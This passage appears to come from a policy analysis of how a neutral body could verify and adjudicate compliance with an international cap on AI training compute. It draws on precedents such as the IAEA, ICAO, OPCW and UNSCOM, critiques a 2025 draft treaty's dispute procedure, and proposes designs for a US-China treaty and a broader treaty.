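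ICAO's technical knowledge of air traffic helped less than one might expect, because the case was about who was responsible for a missile, and criminal investigators had spent years on that question. Similarly, an AI agency's engineers could judge whether 20% utilisation is plausible for B's chips, but they would have no special skill in deciding whether generated data counts as "training". If B argued that inspectors had misread a log, the inspectors' own colleagues would hear the complaint.

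| Who decides | Time taken in the example | Source of technical knowledge | Who can block a finding | The losing state's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state (New START) | About 5 months after Russia halted inspections | Its own specialists | Nobody | Russia suspended participation |
| Political council (IAEA) | 12 days after the inspectors' report, 7 years after the inquiry began | The agency's inspectors | A majority of the Board | Iran announced a new enrichment plant |
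| Independent tribunal (ICJ) | 31 days for an interim order, 26 months for a ruling | Evidence from the parties | Nobody, once the judges have jurisdiction | The United States refused to comply |
| Technical agency (ICAO) | 38 months | Its own staff and outside investigators | A majority of the Council | Russia rejected the finding and appealed |

None of the losing states accepted the finding against it. These cases concerned wars and nuclear programmes and were unusually hard, so they do not show how often states accept findings in general. But a suspected breach of a compute cap by a major power would be a hard case too. The drafters should probably expect B to reject an unfavourable finding, and give more weight to whether State C would believe it. C is more likely to believe a finding from a body that let B answer the charge and did not let A vote.

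### Facts and blame in Syria

In 2014, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began investigating reports of chemical attacks in Syria. Their mandate was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not to say who. In 2015, the Security Council created a separate team, run jointly by the OPCW and the UN, to name those responsible.

After an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the OPCW's inspectors confirmed that the victims had been exposed to sarin, a nerve agent. The joint team concluded in October that the Syrian government had released it. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that autumn. The inspectors could still report that sarin had been used, but no international team was assigned to identify who had used it.

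The OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto there, filled the gap in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. The new investigators published their first report in April 2020 and found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. They left it to the member states to rule on whether Syria had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Syria and Russia rejected the findings.

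Strictly speaking, naming a perpetrator is a finding of fact, but governments fought over it as if it were a verdict. The original mandate probably made it easier to send inspectors to Syria. It also left the most important factual question, who was responsible, to a political body in which the accused had a protector. After the veto, it took more than two years to get another answer.

Under the compute treaty, it may be unclear who is responsible for a run in B's data centre. For example, a company from A might have rented the chips through a reseller in C. Inspectors might establish that the chips did $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations in March without having the authority to ask who ordered the work. If the drafters want the inspectors to trace the customer, they should write this into the mandate before there is a suspect whose allies might oppose it.

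### The compute case under the 2025 draft treaty

Article XI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a dispute procedure with deadlines in hours and days. Suppose the invented treaty adopts this procedure, and A complains on the day B starts its month-long run.

1. Concern. A notifies B and sends the same complaint to the treaty's Director-General and its Executive Council.
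2. Clarification. B must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. It says that the chips are serving customers.
3. Referral. A is not satisfied and asks the Executive Council to help adjudicate. The Council can have the treaty's technical body gather documents and hold closed sessions. A can also ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Council approves one, B must grant access within 24 hours.
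4. Measures. If the Council decides that B has broken the treaty, it can impose more monitoring, require B to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on data centres.

If the Council acted at once, inspectors could be inside the data centre within about a week, with three weeks of the run left. But the Council has no deadline for its decision. At the WTO, A and B would still have more than seven weeks of consultations left a week after the complaint. According to the draft's commentary, the five-day limit is half the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and even five days may be too long.

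At first the Council has two members, the United States and China. It takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, and each member can veto what the technical body does. This could work very well if B is a medium-sized country without a powerful ally, because the two strongest AI powers would both have reason to fear B's model and few governments could defy them together. But if B is allied with either member, that member can protect it by blocking action.

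If B is the United States or China, it sits on the Council that hears the complaint. It can refuse to approve the inspection, to agree that there was a violation, or to support any measures. Even if a finding of breach is not a "proactive" decision, the Council has only two members, so neither can outvote the other. Unlike ICAO's rules, the draft's articles on the Council and on disputes do not require an accused member to stand aside.

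The draft models its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it reverses the way they handle objections. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The council has 41 members, so 31 would have to object. In the draft, one objection is enough. (No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Convention, so nobody knows how well its rule would work.)

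The draft allows the Council to expand, but under a consensus rule, adding members would make it harder to reach a finding. Suppose each member has an 80% chance of being willing to find against B, independently of the others. The chance of a consensus finding against B would be 64% with two members, 33% with five and 11% with ten. If a five-member Council could decide by majority, the chance would be 94%.

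In a dispute between the two leading powers, each would therefore end up judging for itself. The draft partly provides for this. Both countries run their own verification programmes, and the technical body must give them everything it receives. Any member may also take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", without waiting for the Council to find a violation. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but a leading power that had bombed a data centre could presumably block a finding against itself. According to the commentary, no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security, but the hope is that short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling first.

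The draft largely avoids the need for a verdict on declared training runs, because any run above $10^{22}$ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before it starts. A veto then blocks the run rather than a finding of breach, so A could hold up B's training because it was unconvinced or out of spite. Prior approval also does nothing about a run that B never declares.

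### Other AI proposals

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation that would start with almost no power. It would be hosted by a neutral country and issue non-binding guidelines and standards. They think binding dispute resolution and enforcement will probably be necessary in the long run, because AI could shift the balance of power enough to make cheating very tempting. But they expect states to be reluctant at first to hand over decisions that affect national security.

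Erdélyi and Goldsmith draw on work by Abbott and Snidal, who measure how "hard" an international agreement is by how precise its rules are, how far they bind states, and how much authority they delegate to a third party. These can vary separately, so a compute treaty could set a precise and binding cap while leaving each member to judge compliance for itself, as New START did. It is harder to say when states would move on to a tribunal. Erdélyi and Goldsmith expect an informal start to build expertise and consensus, which seems reasonable for most AI rules. But with a compute cap, a state that pulls ahead during the informal years may have less reason to accept a tribunal than it had at the start.

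The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for binding channels for resolving disputes from the outset. The Conference is based in Beijing, and scholars from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Cambridge University led the work. The report says existing ways of resolving AI disputes lack authority and speed, and proposes mediation and arbitration open to governments, companies, research institutions and the public. It cites the WTO as a model of transparent, impartial and enforceable dispute resolution.

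Opening the procedure to companies and researchers would go well beyond the WTO, where only governments can bring cases. It could help with secret breaches, because an engineer could complain when no government was willing to. It could also bring in a huge number of cases. The report's table of recommendations lists who should be able to use the procedure but not who would decide the disputes. WTO appeals have been paralysed since 2019 over the choice of judges.

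*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) also relies on adjudication, but its adjudicators would judge the behaviour of AI systems rather than states. A behaviour would be acceptable if an agreed system of adjudication would judge it so under a convention on rights. The adjudicators would hear only a small minority of cases, and developers would train AI systems to predict their rulings and avoid anything they would forbid. Such a body could decide that a model had behaved unlawfully without deciding whether B had broken a promise to A. The proposal also leaves out military uses, where governments would most resist a judge.

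### Whether a great power would accept a judge

The United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case and Russia from the MH17 case. When the Philippines brought a case about the South China Sea in 2013, China refused to take part. The arbitrators ruled largely for the Philippines in 2016, and China declared the award null and void. So both leading AI powers have rejected a tribunal's ruling on what they saw as a matter of their own security.

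They would have good reasons to do so again. A judge would need to see secret evidence, and a mistaken ruling might make a country lose its lead in a technology it considers vital. A great power also gets less from a tribunal than a weak state does, because it can often punish violations on its own. If a treaty gives a court full powers over military AI, probably neither country will sign it.

One reply is to make the findings advisory. The tribunal would say whether it thought B had broken the treaty, but B would have no legal duty to act on the opinion. GATT panels worked roughly this way, since the loser could block their reports, and most defendants still made some concessions. But governments also object to being blamed. The Board's finding against Iran imposed no penalty by itself, and Iran still responded with a new enrichment plant. Advisory findings would make it easier for a great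 power to sign the treaty, but perhaps not much easier for it to tolerate an accusation.

The drafters could instead narrow what the judge may decide. Great powers have sometimes accepted rulings on such terms, even on matters of war. During the American Civil War, Britain failed to stop its shipyards from supplying warships to the Confederacy, and the United States demanded compensation for the ships those warships sank. In 1871 the two countries agreed on the rules that arbitrators should apply. When the United States also claimed the cost of prolonging the whole war, Britain threatened to leave the arbitration, and the arbitrators set that claim aside. Britain then paid the $15.5 million they awarded for the direct losses.

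Britain knew roughly how much it could lose, and the conduct in question was over. Neither would be true if a tribunal could order B to stop a training run that B thought essential to its defence. The compute treaty might instead limit the tribunal to missed deadlines, false declarations and refusals of access. These breaches need little interpretation, and judges could often rule on them without seeing how a model works. Excluding military sites as well would probably please both great powers, but B could then escape the tribunal by moving its chips to an army base.

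The least demanding reply is to have the body rule only on facts and let governments decide whether those facts amount to a breach. This would not resolve the dispute over generated data, and the Syrian case suggests that an accused government and its allies will also contest factual findings that implicate it.

A great power could also keep the body from learning anything by refusing access. The inspectors could then announce the refusal, as in Maggi's model. The great power would find the refusal hard to deny, and it could not veto the announcement if the inspectors can publish without the council's approval.

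## Combining the functions and keeping the body neutral

Governments will tell less to inspectors who can announce a refusal without anyone's approval. Other functions of a neutral body also conflict, so the drafters have to decide which ones the same people may perform. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which draws on case studies of aviation, nuclear, climate and financial bodies, recommends thinking about functions instead of looking for one institution to copy. Such a body might oversee Microsoft, but the advice is sound. It doesn't settle whether one office can perform all the chosen functions.

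### How the functions obstruct one another

Maggi's multilateral punishments work only if every member hears about a violation, but the mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model has to keep secrets. If one office both reports violations to members and mediates between them, State B will probably never tell it about chips that B failed to declare.

A body that can declare a breach also hears about fewer accidental ones. Suppose a company in B exceeds the cap by mistake, and only B's government knows. If B stays silent, there is a one-in-four chance that the other governments find out, in which case B would lose 10, so the average loss from silence is 2.5. B might lose only 1 by reporting the mistake to an office that just records it and helps to correct it, so B would report it. If the office could declare a breach, and B would lose 4 as a result, B would stay silent.

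The treaty could promise a milder response to states that report themselves, for example one that lowers their payoff by 2. But if a forbidden run is worth 3 to B, B could cheat on purpose, confess and still gain 1. The milder response would have to depend on B giving up the model, which may be impossible to verify.

American aviation regulators had a similar problem in the 1970s. They wanted pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were wary of an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead, and it removes names before passing on the lessons. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not get this protection.

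Investigators who also judge may find it hard to see the faults in a case they have spent months building. In 2002 an EU court overturned three European Commission decisions to block company mergers, and found serious errors in the Commission's analysis. Commission officials had investigated each case and drafted the decision. They might have made the same errors even if the roles had been separate, but the Commission responded to the criticism by starting to have officials from outside the investigating team challenge the team's conclusions.

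### Keeping the functions apart

The simplest remedy is to give the functions to separate organs of one institution, as the IAEA does with its inspectors and its Board. This works fairly well for investigating and judging, because the judges can question a report they did not write. It works less well for protecting confidential information, because the two organs usually have the same head, who can ask to see anyone's files.

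A separate institution protects secrets better, as NASA does for pilots who report safety problems. But people who understand the data centre may then be unable to help settle a dispute about it, and the two institutions would compete for the same few experts. For a compute treaty, separation seems worthwhile for mediation and voluntary accident reports, but probably not for judging, because judges need to see the inspectors' evidence quickly.

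Drafters can also have the body release the same information in stages. Suppose inspectors check 500 data centres every month and 1% of the checks raise a false alarm. That produces 60 false alarms a year, so if there are also two real breaches, 97% of the alarms will be wrong. Publishing every alarm would discredit the body. If a second look clears 95% of the false alarms, only three remain alongside the two real breaches. For export controls, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) likewise recommends investigating when there is reason for suspicion and enforcing only after confirming a violation.

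In the compute case, the inspectors could first seal a copy of B's logs and give B 48 hours to explain them in private. All members would learn on the third day that there was an open question and receive a finding on the fourteenth, when a month-long run would still be only about half finished. Publication on these dates should be automatic, because an official who can choose when to publish will come under pressure to wait.

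Finally, the treaty can fix what may pass from one organ to another:

- Mediators pass nothing to inspectors or judges.
- The office for accident reports passes on lessons, but no names.
- A government's intelligence can tell inspectors where to look, but the judges rule only on evidence that the inspectors gathered and B has seen.
- Inspectors must give the judges anything that helps B as well as anything that harms it.

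The drafters should write exceptions to these rules in advance. If B tells the mediator that it has lost control of a dangerous model, nobody would want the mediator to keep that secret. But the exception would need to define "dangerous", or B would be unsure which admissions would stay confidential.

### How the 2025 draft agreement handles information

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has two organs. The Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors their use, classifies research and consolidates what member states report. The Executive Council, which begins with only the United States and China, sets policy and hears disputes under Article XI.

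The investigators therefore do not judge, but they depend heavily on the Council, which does. The Council appoints the technical body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall him or her. It also adopts the body's budget, which only Council members fund. The Director-General can change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

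The most unusual rule requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates. It "does not filter or withhold information" from them. This may be the only arrangement two rivals would accept, because each can use the information in its own verification programme and neither has to trust the international staff to treat it fairly.

The article's conflicting clauses on disclosure could be disastrous for an informant. Suppose a Chinese engineer uses the technical body's confidential channel to report a secret data centre. One clause requires the body to protect the engineer's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary, but another requires it to give the Chinese government everything. The article doesn't specify which clause takes precedence, and even an anonymous report might identify the engineer through details that only a few people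 knew. The engineer would be safer going directly to the American government, which the draft also allows.

The rule would discourage governments from sharing intelligence for the same reason. If Washington gave the technical body a satellite picture and an informant's account of a Chinese site, Beijing would be entitled to both. The draft's commentary mentions the "third party rule", under which an agency needs the supplier's permission to pass on intelligence it receives. The body could not follow the third party rule and also send everything to both capitals. By Carnegie and Carson's reasoning, each power would keep its best evidence about the other to itself and share mainly what it knew about third countries, so the body might be best informed about the countries that matter least.

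The drafters could let the body withhold informants' names and any intelligence that its supplier has restricted. Each government would then worry about what was being withheld. It might help if the body could use this material only to choose where to send inspectors, and gave both governments the results of each inspection.

The draft has stricter rules for information at the point where inspectors collect it. For training runs large enough to need monitoring, the technical body's staff can review code and data on site under supervision. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away, so data that stays on site cannot leak from the body's headquarters. Inspectors on short-notice visits pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, and both the inspected state and the state that requested the visit must approve the inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that avoiding leaks that endanger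 security has historically been politically crucial to verification.

State C has no right to the information that the United States and China receive. The Council may invite selected states to its discussions and show them sensitive material, so what C learns would depend on the goodwill of the two powers.

### What neutrality depends on

UN weapons inspectors in Iraq lost much of their reputation for neutrality because of who supplied their staff and money. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. For years it had no budget within the UN system and lived on "handouts, especially from Washington", according to an article archived by Global Policy Forum. Governments lent it experts and kept paying them. Its deputy head, Charles Duelfer, recalled in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview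 with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that he was on loan from the US State Department.

UNSCOM needed technology that only a few governments had. The journalist Barton Gellman reported that at least two technicians the United States lent UNSCOM to run its remote cameras worked for the CIA's clandestine service. American agencies also used the UN teams for three years to eavesdrop on Iraq's military without UNSCOM's knowledge, according to a Washington Post report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. UNSCOM's former head, Richard Butler, denied that it had facilitated spying. He may have been sincere, but Iraq had no reason to care whether UNSCOM knew. In Gellman's account, UNSCOM's reliance on contributing governments helped destroy it.

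In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which employed its own staff. But the design limited UNMOVIC's independence in another way by giving the Council a much larger role in management, as the Washington Institute, an American think tank, pointed out. *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC*, a US Defense Department slide, criticizes the body for having only one American among its top leadership, which it says might inhibit the sharing of sensitive intelligence. It predicts that UNMOVIC would be more acceptable internationally but less effective, because it had less American, British and European influence.

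The trade-off is real, but the prediction looks poor in hindsight. UNMOVIC found no stockpiles of banned weapons in the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and neither did the American-led search that followed, which Duelfer later ran.

Members can also put pressure on the head of a neutral body. In April 2002 the member states of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, removed their Director-General, José Bustani, about three years before his term ended. The United States had asked for his removal, according to the Brazilian legal news site Migalhas. Bustani argued that the stated reason, a lack of confidence in him, was vague and that the members had given in to political pressure. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* set the removal aside in July 2003, but by then somebody else had the job. *Casenote*, a legal commentary, says the judgment can be read as taking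 the law in a new direction, because a court was reviewing a decision by a political organ.

Under the draft agreement, neither the United States nor China could recall the Director-General on its own, since the Council acts by consensus. But both would have to agree to a second term, so a Director-General who wanted one would have to avoid upsetting either country. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

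A body's location matters because the host country controls visas. In 1988 the United States refused one to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. A neutral host does not prevent spying. In 2018 Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its network. An AI inspectorate would also have to decide where to put the computers on which it reruns samples of State B's work, because B will suspect tampering if they are in State A.

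Expertise may be the hardest condition to meet. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Ryan Nabil observes that a handful of countries and companies have much of the leading knowledge of AI, and urges the UN to invest in its own expertise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now but labour-intensive. Staffing one post around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, so two posts at each of 100 data centres would need about 840 people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time for organisations that specialise in evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Many of the inspectors would count chips and check seals, which takes less training, but the body would still have to recruit from the companies it inspects.

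Paying for the inspectors should be easier. At $250,000 each, 840 inspectors would cost $210 million a year. If buyers purchased five million AI chips a year, a levy of $42 per chip would cover this. The draft agreement's figures imply a price of roughly $31,000 for a leading chip, so the levy would be little more than 0.1 percent of the price. UNSCOM eventually received money set aside from Iraqi oil sales. A levy would make it harder for one government to punish the inspectors by paying late, though the states that collected it could still withhold the money.

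| What neutrality depends on | How someone could capture it | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | One government blocks candidates or threatens removal | The head leaves soon after a critical report |
| Funding | A large contributor pays late or attaches conditions | Arrears grow after unwelcome findings |
| Staff | Governments lend people who still answer to them | Borrowed staff run equipment that their managers cannot examine |
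| Location | The host refuses visas or spies on the building | Staff from some countries keep missing meetings |
| Expertise | Companies supply the tools and most of the people | The body cannot reproduce a company's figures itself |

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Outsiders could test for bias more rigorously if the body published where its inspectors went, even without saying what they found. Suppose A and B have equal numbers of sites, and the inspectors say they choose 20 sites to visit at random. If they do, there is only about a 2% chance that 15 or more of the visits will be to B.

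### Private auditors as the neutral party

Companies that audit AI developers already have some of the missing expertise, and a treaty could use them instead of creating a large inspectorate. They would have to be independent of the developers they audit, which now mostly decide whether to admit them and on what terms. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may avoid unwelcome findings because they need good relations with developers to get access to the next model. Paying auditors the same fee whatever they find is not enough to prevent this, because they will still want to be hired again.

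In other fields, an auditor's independence often becomes a concern once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its income. If all clients pay equal fees, an auditor needs at least ten to keep each one's share down to 10%, and there may be hardly more than ten frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI might need a higher limit, although audit firms could also take on ordinary AI companies as clients. Selling consulting services to audit clients can also threaten independence. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the following year after concealing huge debts.

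Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and an oversight body to audit the auditors. They also want research into audits funded by insurers, regulators or an industry levy, but say evidence on these alternatives is limited.

An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, by Esther Duflo and colleagues, gives some of the best evidence on how to keep auditors neutral. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their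 pollution. A treaty body could assign auditors in the same way, but the effect might be weaker for AI because a training run is much harder to recheck than a smokestack.

Auditors' nationality is a further obstacle, because neither China nor the United States would see an auditor from the other country as neutral. The founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of auditing organisations, are all in the United States and Britain, and Brundage and colleagues know of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. Chinese law restricts sending important data abroad, and American rules restrict Chinese access to AI technology.

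Private auditors could therefore help most inside each country, by checking companies' declarations before governments submit them. They would be a poor choice for investigating governments. An auditor investigating whether B's army had secretly used a company's data centre would depend on B for its licence and perhaps for its staff's safety.

### A design for the United States and China

In a treaty between two powers that can punish each other, publicity adds little, and neither power is likely to accept a judge. They lack reliable information about each other. They may also find it easier to trust a body with equal numbers of people from each side than one that claims to have no loyalties.

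| Function | Who performs it | What is published | If a party refuses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check declared sites | A joint inspectorate with equal numbers from each country | Visits made and refused, every three months | Inspectors notify both governments within 24 hours |
| Follow up suspicions | The same inspectorate; each government can order ten visits a year without giving reasons | Nothing about individual sites | The other government may refuse one visit in return |
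| Settle disputed facts | An American, a Chinese and a third-country engineer, all named in advance | A short finding after 14 days, without site details | The panel states what it could not rule out |
| Mediate | A broker outside the inspectorate | Only that talks have started or ended | The broker has seven days to arrange other access |
| Declare a breach and respond | Each government for itself | Its reasons | The other government may suspend the cap after 14 days |

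The ten visits solve part of the intelligence problem. A does not have to show anyone its evidence. If it uses two visits to follow tips and chooses the other eight at random, B cannot easily tell which visits were based on tips. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The 2025 draft allows up to 20 short-notice visits a year to each country, but B could block any of them in the Council.

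Suppose B turns the inspectors away on the fifth day of a forbidden run. Both governments have the notice by the sixth day, and the broker tries to arrange access until the twelfth. B might accept a less intrusive check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one proposal in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing. If B rejects this check too, A may suspend the cap on the nineteenth day, with 11 days of the run left.

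That threat works only if B would rather keep the treaty than finish the model. The right to refuse a visit in return could also set off a series of refusals that ends all inspections within weeks. And the design does little for other countries, which learn that a dispute exists but have no part in resolving it.

### A design for a broad treaty

In an agreement with many members, some states will be too weak to punish a violation and too poorly informed to judge one. They need published findings, a body to interpret the rules, and a response that does not depend on each government's willingness to act. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to certify national rules on frontier AI, and an agreement not to export advanced chips to states without a certificate. The design below borrows his use of chips as leverage but divides the work among more bodies.

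| Function | Who performs it | What is published | If a party refuses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | A panel of scientists | Full reports | It has no right of access |
| Receive accident reports | A separate office with no power to accuse | Lessons, without names | It has no right of access |
| Inspect states | An inspectorate with its own staff, paid for by a chip levy | Sites visited, results with margins of error, and every refusal | Public notice after 48 hours |
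| Mediate | A broker from an agreed list, outside the inspectorate | Only that talks have started or ended | Talks do not delay the other steps |
| Interpret rules and declare breaches | Independent judges who took no part in the inspection | A reasoned ruling, with secrets removed | They can rule on the refusal itself within ten days |
| Authorise the response | A council of member states, without the accuser or the accused | Votes and reasons | Chip exports to the state pause after 14 days unless three-quarters of the council objects |

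If B has an innocent reason to keep inspectors out, the broker can look for another way to check the site, and the judges can decide whether the refusal was justified. B's allies on the council would need a large majority to stop the pause in exports. The members would also have to track resales to prevent B from buying chips through a neighbour.

Nabil would doubt the nuclear model behind much of this. He argues that data, algorithms and knowledge of AI are far easier to obtain than nuclear material, that governments disagree about long-term AI risks, and that the UN should act through its existing agencies instead of creating a single global one. Belfield replies in effect that the physical part of AI is unusually easy to control. Many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with each have six to 59 manufacturers.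 For a cap on very large training runs, Belfield has the better argument today. That argument would weaken, and he accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling, if engineers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips or to spread the training across many small sites.

Like certification, the broad design would be weakest against the United States and China, which have most of the computing power. They could start with their own joint inspectorate and let the broader body observe it. That would give State C some independent information without asking either country to accept a foreign judge.

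### Questions to ask of any proposed body

1. What could it find out if the suspected state refused to help?
2. If a government admits a mistake to it, who else will hear, and can they punish the government for it?
3. Who could stop it from publishing a refusal or a finding?
4. Did the people who declare a breach also investigate it?
5. Which governments or companies could remove its head or cut its income after an unwelcome report?
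6. Could its own staff reproduce the figures that a company gives them?
7. How much of a month-long training run would be left by the time it reached a conclusion?
8. Would a state that trusts neither the accuser nor the accused believe what it says?
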